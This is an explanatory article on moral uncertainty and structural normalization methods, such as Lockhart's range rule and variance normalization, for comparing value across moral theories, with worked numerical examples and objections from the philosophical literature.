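# Structural accounts of value comparison between moral theories

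## Why moral theories have no common unit of value

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought morally to do that remains even when all the relevant facts are known. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces it with the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do in either case, but she doesn't know how strong our obligations to distant strangers are.

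Many philosophers who think there is a sensible way to act when unsure which moral theory is true want it to depend on how likely each theory is to be true and how much is at stake if it is. But moral theories have no shared unit for measuring stakes. Structural accounts of value comparison propose building one using only the structure of each theory's valuations, for instance by making the gap between the best and worst options the same size on every theory.

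### Weighing theories by credence and stakes

Under the simplest rule, called My Favorite Theory, a person follows whichever theory they have most credence in (credence is degree of belief, from zero to one), regardless of the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues give a case against it. Susan, a doctor, thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees has moral value and that it has none. One of her options is permissible if it has none and extremely wrong if it has some. A second option is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems like the conscientious choice, even though Susan is certain that some other option is better. A rule that picks one theory and follows it will never recommend that third option.

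To get the third option, a rule has to trade credence off against size. The usual name for what it measures is choiceworthiness, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, define as the net strength of the reasons for choosing an option. People have reason not to lie and reason not to murder, and the second reason is much stronger, so on most theories murder sits much further below a permissible act than a lie does. A choiceworthiness function assigns numbers to options so as to represent a theory's ranking and the sizes of the gaps in it. The rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness is then to choose the option A for which this sum is highest:

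EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the number Tᵢ assigns to A. The formula is a weighted average, with the same form as the expected value of a bet.

The similarity to betting is also the main argument for the rule. Expected value is the standard way of handling uncertainty about facts, and it would be odd if moral uncertainty called for something different. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is sure that one ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. Sophie can't tell whether this doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which attributes make something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, Sophie might have to find out which kind it was before deciding whether to eat chicken.

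The formula adds numbers from different theories, so they must be in the same unit. They don't need a common zero, because raising all of one theory's numbers by the same amount raises the expected choiceworthiness of every option equally and leaves their order unchanged. So only the difference in choiceworthiness between two options has to be comparable across theories.

### The arbitrary unit

The standard way to get such numbers is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose a theory ranks all options, including lotteries in which chance decides between them, and suppose the ranking satisfies four axioms:

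- Completeness: of any two options, one is at least as choiceworthy as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as choiceworthy as B, and B as C, then A is at least as choiceworthy as C.
- Continuity: roughly, no option is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it can't be offset.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportions, leaves their order alone.

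Then there is a choiceworthiness function whose expected values reproduce the ranking. This function represents the relative sizes of the gaps between options as well as their order. If A is above B and B above C, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C exactly when B for certain is as choiceworthy as an even chance of A or C.

But the theorem fixes the function only up to a positive affine transformation. If CW represents the theory, then so does k × CW + c, for any positive number k and any number c. Measurement theorists call this an interval scale, on which ratios of differences are meaningful but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. This is harmless within a single theory, because every permitted function yields the same ranking, but it is a problem when comparing theories. Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, likens averaging incomparable theories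 to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. Carr also describes two theories that suggest the problem is more than a technicality, one on which happiness is the only source of value and another on which the cultivation of virtue is. Neither theory provides a rate for exchanging happiness for virtue, since each gives one of the two no value.

An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows how much can depend on the unit of value. A person has 50% credence in each of two theories and must choose between options A, B and C.

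| Option | T1 | T2 | Expected choiceworthiness | T2 divided by ten | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

C wins narrowly if the numbers are taken at face value, but dividing the T2 column by ten makes B win easily. This division does not change T2 itself, since C is still best, A is still worst, and the gap between A and B is still nine times the gap between B and C. If the original T2 column is multiplied by k, C wins when k is above 0.9, B wins when k is between 1/90 and 0.9, and A wins when k is below 1/90. Each option therefore wins under some choice of unit, and neither theory determines which unit to use.

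### Swamping

Even total and average utilitarianism, which look like good candidates for sharing a natural unit, are hard to compare this way. Both value only happiness, and they differ only over whether to rank worlds by its sum or its mean. But in *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden (2016) shows that counting a unit of total happiness the same as a unit of average happiness has an implication that Hedden finds crazy. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness, from x to x/2. On totalism, the policy gains 24 billion × x/2 − 6 billion × x = 6 billion x. On averagism, it loses x/2. The gain is 12 billion times the loss, so a person who maximizes expected choiceworthiness must adopt the policy unless they are more than 99.9999999916% sure that averagism is right.

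The usual word for it is swamping: one theory decides nearly every choice, despite low credence, because the chosen numbers represent its stakes as far larger. A bigger unit for averagism only moves the problem. Count average happiness 12 billion times over and, at equal credence, the two theories balance exactly when the population reaches 24 billion. But keep the same halving of average happiness and let the population stop at 18 billion, and averagism outweighs totalism by two to one; let it reach 60 billion, and totalism outweighs averagism by four to one. Hedden doesn't object to there being a crossover somewhere. On totalism more really is at stake as the possible increase grows, and on averagism it isn't. The complaint is that somebody has to decide where the crossover falls, and nothing in either theory settles it. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*,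 show that the pull toward totalism is systematic: as the number of lives at stake grows, the expectational approach increasingly favors the total view and its close relatives, even for people who think them unlikely. (Greaves and Ord, unlike Hedden, lean toward accepting the result.)

Swamping can occur without huge populations. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and puts the remaining 0.0001% in a near-absolutist view, on which one ought not to lie unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. The obvious way to compare the two theories is to give saving a life the same value in both. The one-in-a-million credence is then enough to rule out any lie that would save fewer than about 10^94 people.

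### Sceptics and structuralists

James Hudson, Edward Gracely, and Johan Gustafsson with Olle Torpman hold that choiceworthiness is never comparable across theories, and John Broome holds that it almost never is. In *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories* (1996), Gracely calls the comparison "intrinsically invalid" and advises people to act on the most defensible system, which is My Favorite Theory.

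Cases like Hedden's can show at most that particular pairs of theories resist comparison, as MacAskill and colleagues point out. The arbitrary-unit argument is general, but it assumes that there is nothing more to a theory's valuations than its ranking of options and lotteries. Opponents of the sceptics can reject this assumption and look in the content of theories for a shared value or reason, as Tarsney (2018) does in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* for classes of theories with common principles. Or they can accept the assumption and try to derive a unit from the ranking anyway.

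A structural account, as MacAskill and colleagues define it, gives moral theories a common unit using only structural features of each theory's ranking, such as where the best and worst options lie, or mathematical features of the numbers it assigns, such as their mean, sum or spread. The content of the options makes no difference, so if a murder and a broken promise traded places in a theory's ranking, every structural account would assign that theory the same unit as before. The best-known proposal, Ted Lockhart's, makes the distance between the best and worst options equal across theories. A later one equalizes the variance.

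Structural accounts are appealing partly because they need only the interval scale that the theorem supplies. If all of a theory's numbers are multiplied by k, the distance between its best and worst options also grows by a factor of k, so dividing each number by that distance cancels the k. This removes the arbitrary unit, and the gaps between options are the same whichever permitted function one starts from. Dividing by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, has the same effect. In the table above, dividing by the distance between best and worst gives T1 and T2 the same range, and B wins.

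Rescaling is also attractive because it limits swamping. Hedden's policy choice has two options, adopt or refuse. If one equalizes the best and worst values across the theories within that choice, the gap between adopting and refusing is the same size on both, and the person should adopt the policy only if they find totalism at least as likely as averagism. The underlying thought is that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on the decision.

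### What a normalization might claim

Economists faced a version of this problem well before moral philosophers did. They represent a person's preferences by a utility function, and the same theorem leaves the unit of that function arbitrary. As Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate, utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob. Economists also have a structural answer, the "zero-one rule", which sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and everyone's best at 1.

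The parallel is close mathematically but looser elsewhere. Hedden notes that with people we have evidence besides their preferences. Two patients who undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar neural activity are plausibly suffering to a similar degree. It is hard to find similar evidence for theories. Andrew Sepielli has suggested using blame. If two theories prescribe similar blame for an act, perhaps the reasons against the act are equally weighty on both. But a theory may prescribe no blame for anyone, say because justified blame on that theory requires a kind of free will that nobody has. We could not then use blame to judge the weight of its reasons against murder.

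Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set out three things someone might mean by proposing a normalization (a rescaling that gives theories a shared unit). The comparison with people is most useful for distinguishing these meanings.

The boldest claim for a structural account is that it describes how theories really compare. The equivalent claim about people would be that everyone's best outcome really is equally good for them, and everyone's worst outcome equally bad.

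A second claim is that one should use the normalized numbers even if the true comparison is different. A "utility monster" is a person whose preferences are vastly stronger than everyone else's. One might accept that they are that strong and still scale them down before making a collective decision, because it seems unfair for one person to have so much influence. Similarly, one might accept that utilitarianism and the near-absolutist view agree about the value of a life, and still refuse to let a one-in-a-million credence settle every question about lying.

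The third and most modest claim is that when there is no fact about how two theories compare, a normalization is still a principled way to put them on one scale so that a person can decide how to act. Similarly, in range voting, every voter scores the candidates between fixed limits, and nobody has to believe that one voter's 10 expresses the same strength of feeling as another's.

The case for a structural account depends a great deal on which of these claims is meant. The appeal to equal say looks weak as an argument for the first claim because, as Sepielli and MacAskill and colleagues both observe, one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If little is at stake in a decision according to a theory, an accurate comparison should show that. (The statistical paper records a disagreement among its co-authors about whether equal say bears on real comparisons at all.) The appeal is much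 stronger as an argument for the third claim. If there is no fact about relative stakes, a scale that systematically favored one theory would be an unjustified bias. The second claim is more awkward to defend because its defender has to explain why a person should set aside comparisons that they accept as true, and the explanation will probably have to rest on how bad swamping is.

If the sceptics are right, the first claim is false and the second has no true comparisons to override, but the third survives, so even a thoroughgoing sceptic could consistently adopt a structural rule. Similarly, a counterexample in which two theories plainly compare differently from what a structural rule implies refutes the first claim but does not affect the third. The third faces a different objection from Gustafsson (2022). In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, he still regards exchange rates between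 theories as arbitrary, but argues that rules that don't rely on real comparisons, such as variance normalization, can lead a person into a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory they give any credence to.

MacAskill and colleagues reject structural accounts of how theories really compare, but use variance normalization as a fallback when theories cannot be compared. Lockhart's intention is less clear. Under his rule, the highest degrees of rightness on competing theories "should be considered equal". This reads more like an instruction for handling theories than a claim about how they actually compare, though readers have interpreted it both ways.

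## Lockhart's rule: equal best and worst options

Ted Lockhart made the first proposal of this kind for moral theories, in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). His Principle of Equity among Moral Theories applies to one choice at a time. Take the options a person actually has. The best of them on one theory counts as exactly as choiceworthy as the best of them on every other theory, even if those are different options, and the worst options on each theory count as equal too. (Lockhart writes of degrees of moral rightness, but the idea is the same.) In symbols, the number that theory Tᵢ assigns to option A becomes

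nᵢ(A) = (CWᵢ(A) − minᵢ) ÷ (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where maxᵢ and minᵢ are the highest and lowest numbers that Tᵢ assigns to any available option. Each theory's best option then scores 1, its worst scores 0, and the rest fall in between in their original proportions. The person picks the option with the highest average score, weighting each theory by their credence in it.

The formula is undefined for a theory on which all the options are equally good, because it would divide by zero. Lockhart therefore counts every option as maximally right on that theory. Any other constant would work as well, since adding the same amount to every option's average doesn't change which average is highest.

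When there are only two options, every theory that isn't indifferent between them gives 1 to one and 0 to the other, so the rule selects whichever option is better according to theories with more total credence. How much better it is on each theory makes no difference. Under the rule, someone with 51% credence in a theory on which A is very slightly better than B, and 49% in a theory on which A is a catastrophe, should choose A. That is an odd result for a rule meant to let stakes count, and it leads to much of the trouble with Lockhart's proposal.

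### Fair competition and equal say

Lockhart expected critics to suspect that he had invented the principle just to rescue the idea of hedging between theories. He replied, in a passage quoted by MacAskill and colleagues, that one might think of it as "a principle of fair competition among moral theories". Democracies similarly count every qualified voter's ballot equally, however strongly the voter feels. The closest voting system is range voting, in which the candidate with the highest total score wins. However, a human voter may keep all their scores within a narrow range, such as 4 to 6, while under Lockhart's rule every theory uses the whole scale.

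The economists' zero-one rule is the same formula applied to people's utilities. Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility simply represents strength of preference, this rule is the only way to compare utilities between people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this is clearly false, since one could equalize many other statistics instead.

The voting analogy is based on the idea of equal say. MacAskill and colleagues use this term to mean that a theory's influence across a wide variety of decisions should be proportional to the person's credence in it and depend on nothing else. The aim is neutrality, but a unit that seems harmless can undermine it, as happened in Hedden's comparison of total and average utilitarianism.

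Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objected to Lockhart that one can't be unfair to a theory. Someone might be called unfair to Kantianism for having too little credence in it, but it is no injustice to Kantianism if it loses out in the calculation. This objection counts against using equal say to judge how theories really compare, but not against using it as a fallback for theories that can't be compared.

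### Why the extremes?

Even if equal say is the right aim, it isn't clear why it should mean equal best and worst options. Amartya Sen raised this question about the zero-one rule in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), noting that one could just as symmetrically set each person's worst alternative at 0 and the sum of their utilities at 1. When the worst is 0, the sum is the mean times the number of alternatives, so if everyone has the same number of alternatives, this rule equalizes the distance from the mean to the minimum. Sepielli raised the same question about Lockhart's rule and mentioned the distance from the maximum to the mean as another quantity one could equalize. Both pointed out that nothing seemed to favor one of these rules over the others.

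Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that something does, because the two rivals do not give mirror-image theories equal say. For example, on a top-heavy theory, nine of ten options are worth 0 and one is worth −10. On the matching bottom-heavy theory, nine are worth 0 and one is worth +10.

| | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | 1 |
| Maximum to mean | 1 | 9 |
| Mean to minimum | 9 | 1 |
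| Maximum to minimum | 10 | 10 |

Equalizing the distance from maximum to mean shrinks the bottom-heavy theory ninefold relative to the top-heavy one, so its one triumph counts for a ninth as much as the other's one disaster. Equalizing the distance from mean to minimum shrinks the top-heavy theory ninefold instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see no reason to treat rare and extreme goods differently from rare and extreme evils. If they are right, the two theories should get the same weight, as they do when their ranges are equalized. This at least partly answers the charge that Lockhart's rule is arbitrary, although a rule could pass this test and still distribute influence badly in other cases.

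### The murderer at the door

The main counterexample to range normalization requires distinguishing narrow rules from broad ones. Lockhart's rule is narrow, to use Sen's term, because it rescales the theories for each choice using only the options then available. A broad rule uses a single scale fixed over all the choices a person might face.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone with 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and the person can save their family by lying.

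The absolutist theory has roughly two levels, permissible and impermissible, so the lie drops from the top of the scale to the bottom. On bounded utilitarianism, the top and bottom are remote possibilities, and the options in almost every real choice fall within a small part of the middle. Broad range normalization still makes the two scales the same length. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, the utilitarian scale is 20 billion lives long, so the lie is as bad on absolutism as the loss of 20 billion lives is on utilitarianism. At 1% credence in absolutism, the lie is worth telling only if it saves about 200 million people. Even at 0.000001% credence, it must save about 200. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this incredible, and it is hard to disagree. The range depends only on the best and worst options, so a theory that puts nearly all its options at those extremes gets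 far more influence than one that spreads them through the middle.

But the case doesn't apply to the rule Lockhart proposed, narrow range normalization, which favors the lie by 99 to 1 if the only options are to lie or tell the truth. The case also relies on taking the range over all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues themselves prefer a broad method that averages the range across the sets of options a person might face, weighted by how probable each set is beforehand. Few choices involve anything like billions of lives, so utilitarianism's average range would probably be much shorter, and the lie would then have to save fewer people.

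### Trouble with rescaling each choice

Lockhart's narrow rule gives the right verdict on the lie, but that verdict is not very secure. Suppose the family has four members, and the person at the door could also set off a bomb that would kill a thousand people, which both theories condemn.

| Option | Bounded utilitarianism | Rescaled | Absolutism, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.990 |
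| Tell the truth | −4 | 0.996 | 1 | 0.996 |
| Set off the bomb | −1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lockhart's rule now implies that the person should tell the truth and let the family die, because the options include setting off a bomb, which nobody would consider doing. This violates Contraction Consistency, the principle that removing options that were not among the best should leave the best options unchanged.

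Adding the third option also changes the comparison between the theories. The gap between lying and telling the truth was equally large on both theories when there were two options, but with three, the utilitarian gap is 0.4% of the absolutist one. Sepielli objected to this kind of inconsistency. He also objected that Lockhart's rule doesn't allow a decision to matter more on one theory than on another. Whether to tell a lie might be a small matter for a utilitarian and a serious one for a Kantian, but the rule makes the gap between the best and worst options the same size on both theories.

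Rescaling each choice can also send a person round in a circle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this for every narrow method based on a statistic of the theories' numbers, with three theories and three options:

| | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When a person chooses between two options at a time, a narrow method rescales the gap between them to the same size on every theory, however large or small it was. The method therefore registers only which option is better on each theory, and it favors the option that is better on the theories in which the person has more total credence.

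- Between A and B, theories R and T favor B, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
- Between B and C, theories R and S favor C, so C wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
- Between C and A, theories S and T favor A, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

The person should choose B over A, C over B and A over C. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with credences in place of votes. A broad method instead keeps the numbers in the table fixed, so A averages 0.9, B 1.0 and C 1.1, and the choices no longer form a cycle.

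Sepielli also objects that Lockhart's rule can require a person to knowingly follow a course of action that is worse than some alternative on every theory they give any credence to. Tarsney counts this objection among the fatal ones. For example, suppose someone divides their credence equally among three theories and gets three separate offers, each of which they can accept or refuse. Refusing is worth 0 on every theory.

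| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first offer | +1 | +1 | −10 |
| Accept the second offer | +1 | −10 | +1 |
| Accept the third offer | −10 | +1 | +1 |
| Accept all three | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Two-thirds of the person's credence favors accepting each offer, so under Lockhart's rule they accept all three, which is worse on every theory than refusing them all. A defender could advise treating the offers as a single choice among plans, in which case the rule favors refusing all three. But then the right action depends on how one divides a series of decisions, and it isn't clear who decides that. Gustafsson raises a similar objection against My Favorite Theory and variance normalization.

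### Broad or narrow

A broad rule would avoid the circle and the bad bargain, but it is more vulnerable to another of Sepielli's objections, that many theories have no best or worst option. On total utilitarianism, for instance, one can always improve a world by adding another happy life. This is usually not a problem for a narrow rule, because any finite list of options has a best and a worst member. Sepielli suggested, without endorsing it, a broad variant of Lockhart's principle that equalizes the best and worst *conceivable* options. As Tarsney reports, Sepielli recognized that this variant can't handle theories without a maximum or minimum, which include most forms of consequentialism.

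The choice between broad and narrow arises for any structural rule, and two 2020 works that share two authors, MacAskill and Ord, reach different conclusions about it. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favors broad methods. The circle counts against narrow methods, though perhaps not decisively. The more important reason is that only a broad method lets some decisions have higher stakes on one theory than on another. But a broad method is much harder to use, since one would need to know roughly where an option falls among all the options one might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they want a criterion for which choices are correct, and they leave open what procedure people should try to follow.

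In their book, MacAskill and colleagues give more weight to usability and tentatively prefer narrow methods. They also think narrow methods cope better with "infectious" incomparability, the danger that a little credence in a theory on which options are incomparable will make a person's options incomparable overall. They admit that narrow methods violate Contraction Consistency, and that someone could reasonably prefer broad methods for that reason. The usual objection to such violations is that a person who chooses in circles is open to a money pump, a series of trades that leads from A to B to C and back to a slightly worse version of A. They doubt this, citing work by Arif Ahmed. Violations also invite tactical voting in elections, but moral theories aren't agents and can't vote tactically.

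The disagreement is partly about what a normalization is for. The article leaves open whether it should describe real comparisons, while the book uses it only where theories are incomparable. In those cases there are no facts about relative stakes to get wrong, so the complaint about stakes loses its force. The three offers are harder to set aside because the result is a loss according to each theory separately, so one can see that the person has chosen badly without comparing the theories.

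## Equalizing the variance of each theory

The proposal in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* is to equalize the variance of each theory instead of its range, so that every option affects the scale, not only the best and the worst. To normalize a theory this way, one subtracts its mean from each of its numbers and divides by its standard deviation:

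zᵢ(A) = (CWᵢ(A) − μᵢ) ÷ σᵢ

Here μᵢ is the average of the numbers Tᵢ assigns to the options. The standard deviation σᵢ is the square root of their variance, which is their average squared distance from μᵢ. The person then maximizes expected choiceworthiness with these scores. Statisticians call them z-scores and use them to compare quantities that have no common unit.

Suppose there are six equally weighted options. One theory assigns them just two levels of value, and another puts most of them near the middle, with one outlier at each end.

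| Option | Two-level theory | z-score | Outlier theory | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.70 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −0.34 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 6 | 0.34 |
| E | 0 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 0 | −1 | 10 | 1.70 |

The standard deviation is 0.5 for the two-level theory and about 2.94 for the outlier theory. Suppose someone with 20% credence in the two-level theory and 80% in the outlier theory has to choose between B and D, with the scales still fixed over all six options. With equal ranges, B is ahead by 1 on the two-level theory and D is ahead by 0.2 on the outlier theory. Weighting by credence gives 0.20 for B and 0.16 for D, so B wins. With equal variances, the gaps are 2 and 0.68, and weighting gives 0.40 for B and 0.54 for D, so D wins.

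Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider two other measures of spread. The mean absolute difference is the average gap between two options picked at random. The mean absolute deviation from the median is the average distance between an option and the middle one. Each rule has its own threshold for this choice:

| What the rule equalizes | B wins if credence in the two-level theory is above |
|---|---|
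| Range | 16.7% |
| Mean absolute difference | 24.3% |
| Variance | 25.4% |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 33.3% |

Only range normalization makes 20% credence in the two-level theory enough to determine the outcome. The other three methods are harder to choose between, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues doubt that intuitions about cases can settle the choice. The choice matters only when theories differ in shape. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that they all give the same result when the theories are exactly symmetric, for example when one theory is the other with its options shuffled.

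### Distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two formal arguments that try to make "equal say" precise. One starts from the observation that a theory has no influence if it assigns every option the same number. Perhaps, then, a theory's say is its distance from such indifference.

To measure the distance, treat a theory's numbers as coordinates. If there are two options and a theory assigns −4 to the first and 1 to the second, it is the point (−4, 1). The indifferent theories lie along the diagonal, where both coordinates are equal, and the nearest of them is (−1.5, −1.5). The straight-line distance is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.54. With n options the nearest indifferent theory always assigns each option the original theory's mean, so the distance is

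√(Σ (CW(A) − μ)²) = √n × σ

Equalizing the distance therefore equalizes the standard deviation, and with it the variance. (The article says that the distance equals the standard deviation, which leaves out the √n. For a fixed set of options this is harmless, because the factor is the same for every theory. It could matter for a broad method that averages over choices of different sizes, since using distances would give extra weight to choices with many options.)

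But straight-line distance is only one kind of distance. The l1 distance adds up the absolute differences option by option. With this distance, the nearest indifferent theory sits at the median, so the argument supports equalizing the mean absolute deviation from the median. The l-infinity distance counts only the largest single difference. The nearest indifferent theory then sits halfway between the best and worst values, at a distance of half the range, so the argument supports range normalization. Infinitely many other measures of distance lie between these two.

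So the argument excludes the rules that use the distance from the mean to one extreme, but not Lockhart's. The reason to prefer the straight-line distance is that only it treats all directions in the space alike. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that "mathematical taste" might favor another distance, and it isn't obvious why someone deciding what to do should care about this geometric property.

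### Voting power

The other argument adapts the idea of voting power from voting theory. A person's voting power is the chance that their vote decides the election if all the ways other people might vote are equally likely. The argument replaces the vote with a tiny increase in a person's credence in one theory, and replaces other people's votes with a prior probability distribution over how the rest of that person's credence might be spread.

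Suppose A is better than B by d according to some theory, and credence in that theory rises by a tiny amount p. This changes the choice between A and B only if B was ahead by less than about p × d. The chance of such a near tie is proportional to p × d, so doubling d doubles the chance that the rise is decisive. Near ties among three options are so much rarer that one can ignore them. Across all pairs of options, the chance of being decisive is proportional to the theory's mean absolute difference. If equal say means an equal chance of being decisive, the quantity to equalize is the mean absolute difference.

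But how much better the new choice is on the theory also matters. The gain from switching is d, so the expected gain is proportional to p × d². A gap of 10 is ten times as likely to be decisive as a gap of 1, and the gain is ten times as large when it is, so it adds a hundred times as much to the expected gain. The average squared gap between two randomly chosen options is twice the variance, so equalizing the expected gain means equalizing the variance.

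The argument could be circular, because measuring the gain requires a unit, and the argument is supposed to supply that unit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the normalization that measures the gain to be the same one the person uses to choose. They prove that only variance normalization meets this condition.

The proof requires a prior that is smooth, takes almost every pattern of values into account, and keeps certain averages finite. The prior must also be symmetric between options, so that none is more likely than another to have the higher value. And the chance that an option is available must not depend on which other options are available.

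These assumptions describe ignorance reasonably well, but they don't fit actual moral theories very well. Nearly all theories condemn setting off a bomb in a crowd, so the choice between doing that and doing nothing is almost never close. A theory that gets most of its variance from gaps like this one will rarely affect a decision, yet the rule scales down all its other gaps to compensate. In the comments on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*, one reader makes a related objection to symmetry, arguing that arbitrary reshuffling destroys the structure of real options. A defender can reply that voting power is meant to ignore how people actually vote. That seems fair if the aim is neutrality in advance, but theories with equal say in this sense needn't have equal influence over the decisions a person actually faces.

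Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, derive the variance rule in a different way. They want to train software agents whose rewards come from several moral theories, and they give each theory the same budget for buying votes. If votes are unrestricted, a theory on which A is only slightly better than B can spend its whole budget on A, and compromise options may never win. So they let each theory's votes differ from its valuations only in scale and zero point. Under certain assumptions, this results in variance normalization.

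### The case for the range

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that variance normalization is "the uniquely best" statistical method because variance is the only quantity both arguments support, and because it results from what they consider the most natural version of each. This is a good reason to prefer it, but it depends on two judgments about what is natural, one of them about geometry.

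Armstrong describes the same collaboration less favorably in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, writing that "in a certain sense, this work failed", since the collaborators found no normalization clearly superior to the others in every way. Range normalization, which he calls the dumbest of them, had the best formal properties. The joint article rejects the rule that most appealed to him, which equalizes the distance from the mean to the maximum. He favored it because he sees an agent's job as getting from a random policy to the best one.

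Economists have meanwhile derived range normalization from axioms. They call the zero-one rule relative utilitarianism, and Peitler and Schlag (2024) give a recent derivation in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. As their main new axiom, they propose that removing an option shouldn't change how the rest rank if each person is indifferent between that option and some lottery over the rest, since it then adds no new level of value for anyone. They combine this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, equal treatment of people, respect for unanimous preferences, and a ban on using preferences about unavailable options. If there are enough possible options, only narrow range normalization satisfies all these axioms. A parallel set yields the broad version.

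With these six options, variance normalization violates the new axiom. Removing C and E, whose values on both theories lie within the range of the other four, lowers the threshold for choosing B over D from 25.4% to 21.7%. Someone with 23% credence in the two-level theory therefore switches from D to B. If the ranges are equalized instead, removing C and E does not change the threshold.

The disagreement is about whether it matters how many options a theory puts at each level. Peitler and Schlag's axiom implies that it doesn't. But anyone persuaded by the case of the murderer at the door has a reason to reject the axiom, because that case depends on how many options absolutism puts at the extremes. Range normalization is also sensitive to irrelevant options, as the bomb case showed, and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces the objection to such sensitivity back to Arrow.

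Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) raises a different worry about variance. It describes a game in which two players maximize the sum of their variance-normalized utilities, and one of them should expect to lose by cooperating. Such an expected loss is a serious defect in a bargain between people, who can refuse to take part, but it is less clearly a defect for moral theories, which have no such option.

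### How much each option weighs

So far each option has had the same weight, and this causes trouble when one option is really two. MacAskill and colleagues give this example:

| Option | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. Now suppose the person realizes that there are two ways of doing D, with no morally relevant difference between them. Counting D twice raises the variance to 59.2 on T1 and 66.2 on T2, so T2's values have to be scaled down relative to T1's. As a result, someone with 39% credence in T1 should choose D when it is counted once, but A when D is counted twice.

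The repair is to give options a measure, a set of weights that add up to one. If each of the four options has weight 1/4, then splitting D also splits its weight, either evenly into two eighths or unevenly, and the means and variances stay the same.

Armstrong found a related problem that weights alone may not solve. Suppose a person has an even chance of facing either of two choices. The first matters only on T1 and the second only on T2, and the stakes have the same spread on both theories. The papers for the second choice may be in blue or black ink, and the person will see which before deciding. If the options are whole policies, taking the ink into account adds policies that act one way for blue and another for black. These added policies have middling value on T2, so if all policies have equal weight, T2's variance falls by half. Normalizing then raises T2's influence by about 41%,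 even though nobody thinks the ink matters. T2's range stays the same.

This particular problem disappears if one calculates the variance within each choice and averages over choices, because the blue and black versions then have the same variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this form, and Ecoffet and Lehman also average the variance over the situations their software encounters.

It is harder to say where the weights should come from. If they came from the person's current credences about which options they will face, the comparison between theories would shift whenever the person learned something or made a decision. The person could then be required to choose an option they knew they would regret once they had chosen it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore use the person's fundamental prior, roughly the credences they would have before any evidence. This prior never changes,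 but it may differ between people, so two people with the same credences in the same moral theories could get different exchange rates between those theories. That is tolerable in a fallback for incomparable theories, but much stranger in an account of how theories really compare. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggests picking a theory at random and taking the policy it ranks highest, which would at least keep the weight on policies somebody might want to follow.

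A great deal depends on these weights. Take a theory on which some acts are forbidden, all equally bad, and everything else is equally permissible. If the forbidden acts have total weight q, the gap between permissible and forbidden is 1 ÷ √(q(1 − q)) standard deviations. That is 2 if half of all options are forbidden, about 10 if one in a hundred is, and about 100 if one in ten thousand is. So variance normalization doesn't always restrain absolutist theories. It gives a prohibition more force the rarer violations are among possible options, and few people could say even roughly how rare that is. (Variance does have one practical advantage, which another commenter on Armstrong's post mentions: one can estimate it by sampling, without searching for the very best and worst.)

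Weights also allow the rule to cover many theories with no best or worst option, provided the extreme options have little enough weight. Suppose a theory values a series of options at 2, 4, 8 and so on indefinitely. The variance is finite if each option has one-eighth the weight of the previous one, but if each has one-quarter, the mean is finite and the variance is infinite, so the theory's values cannot be rescaled to a common variance.

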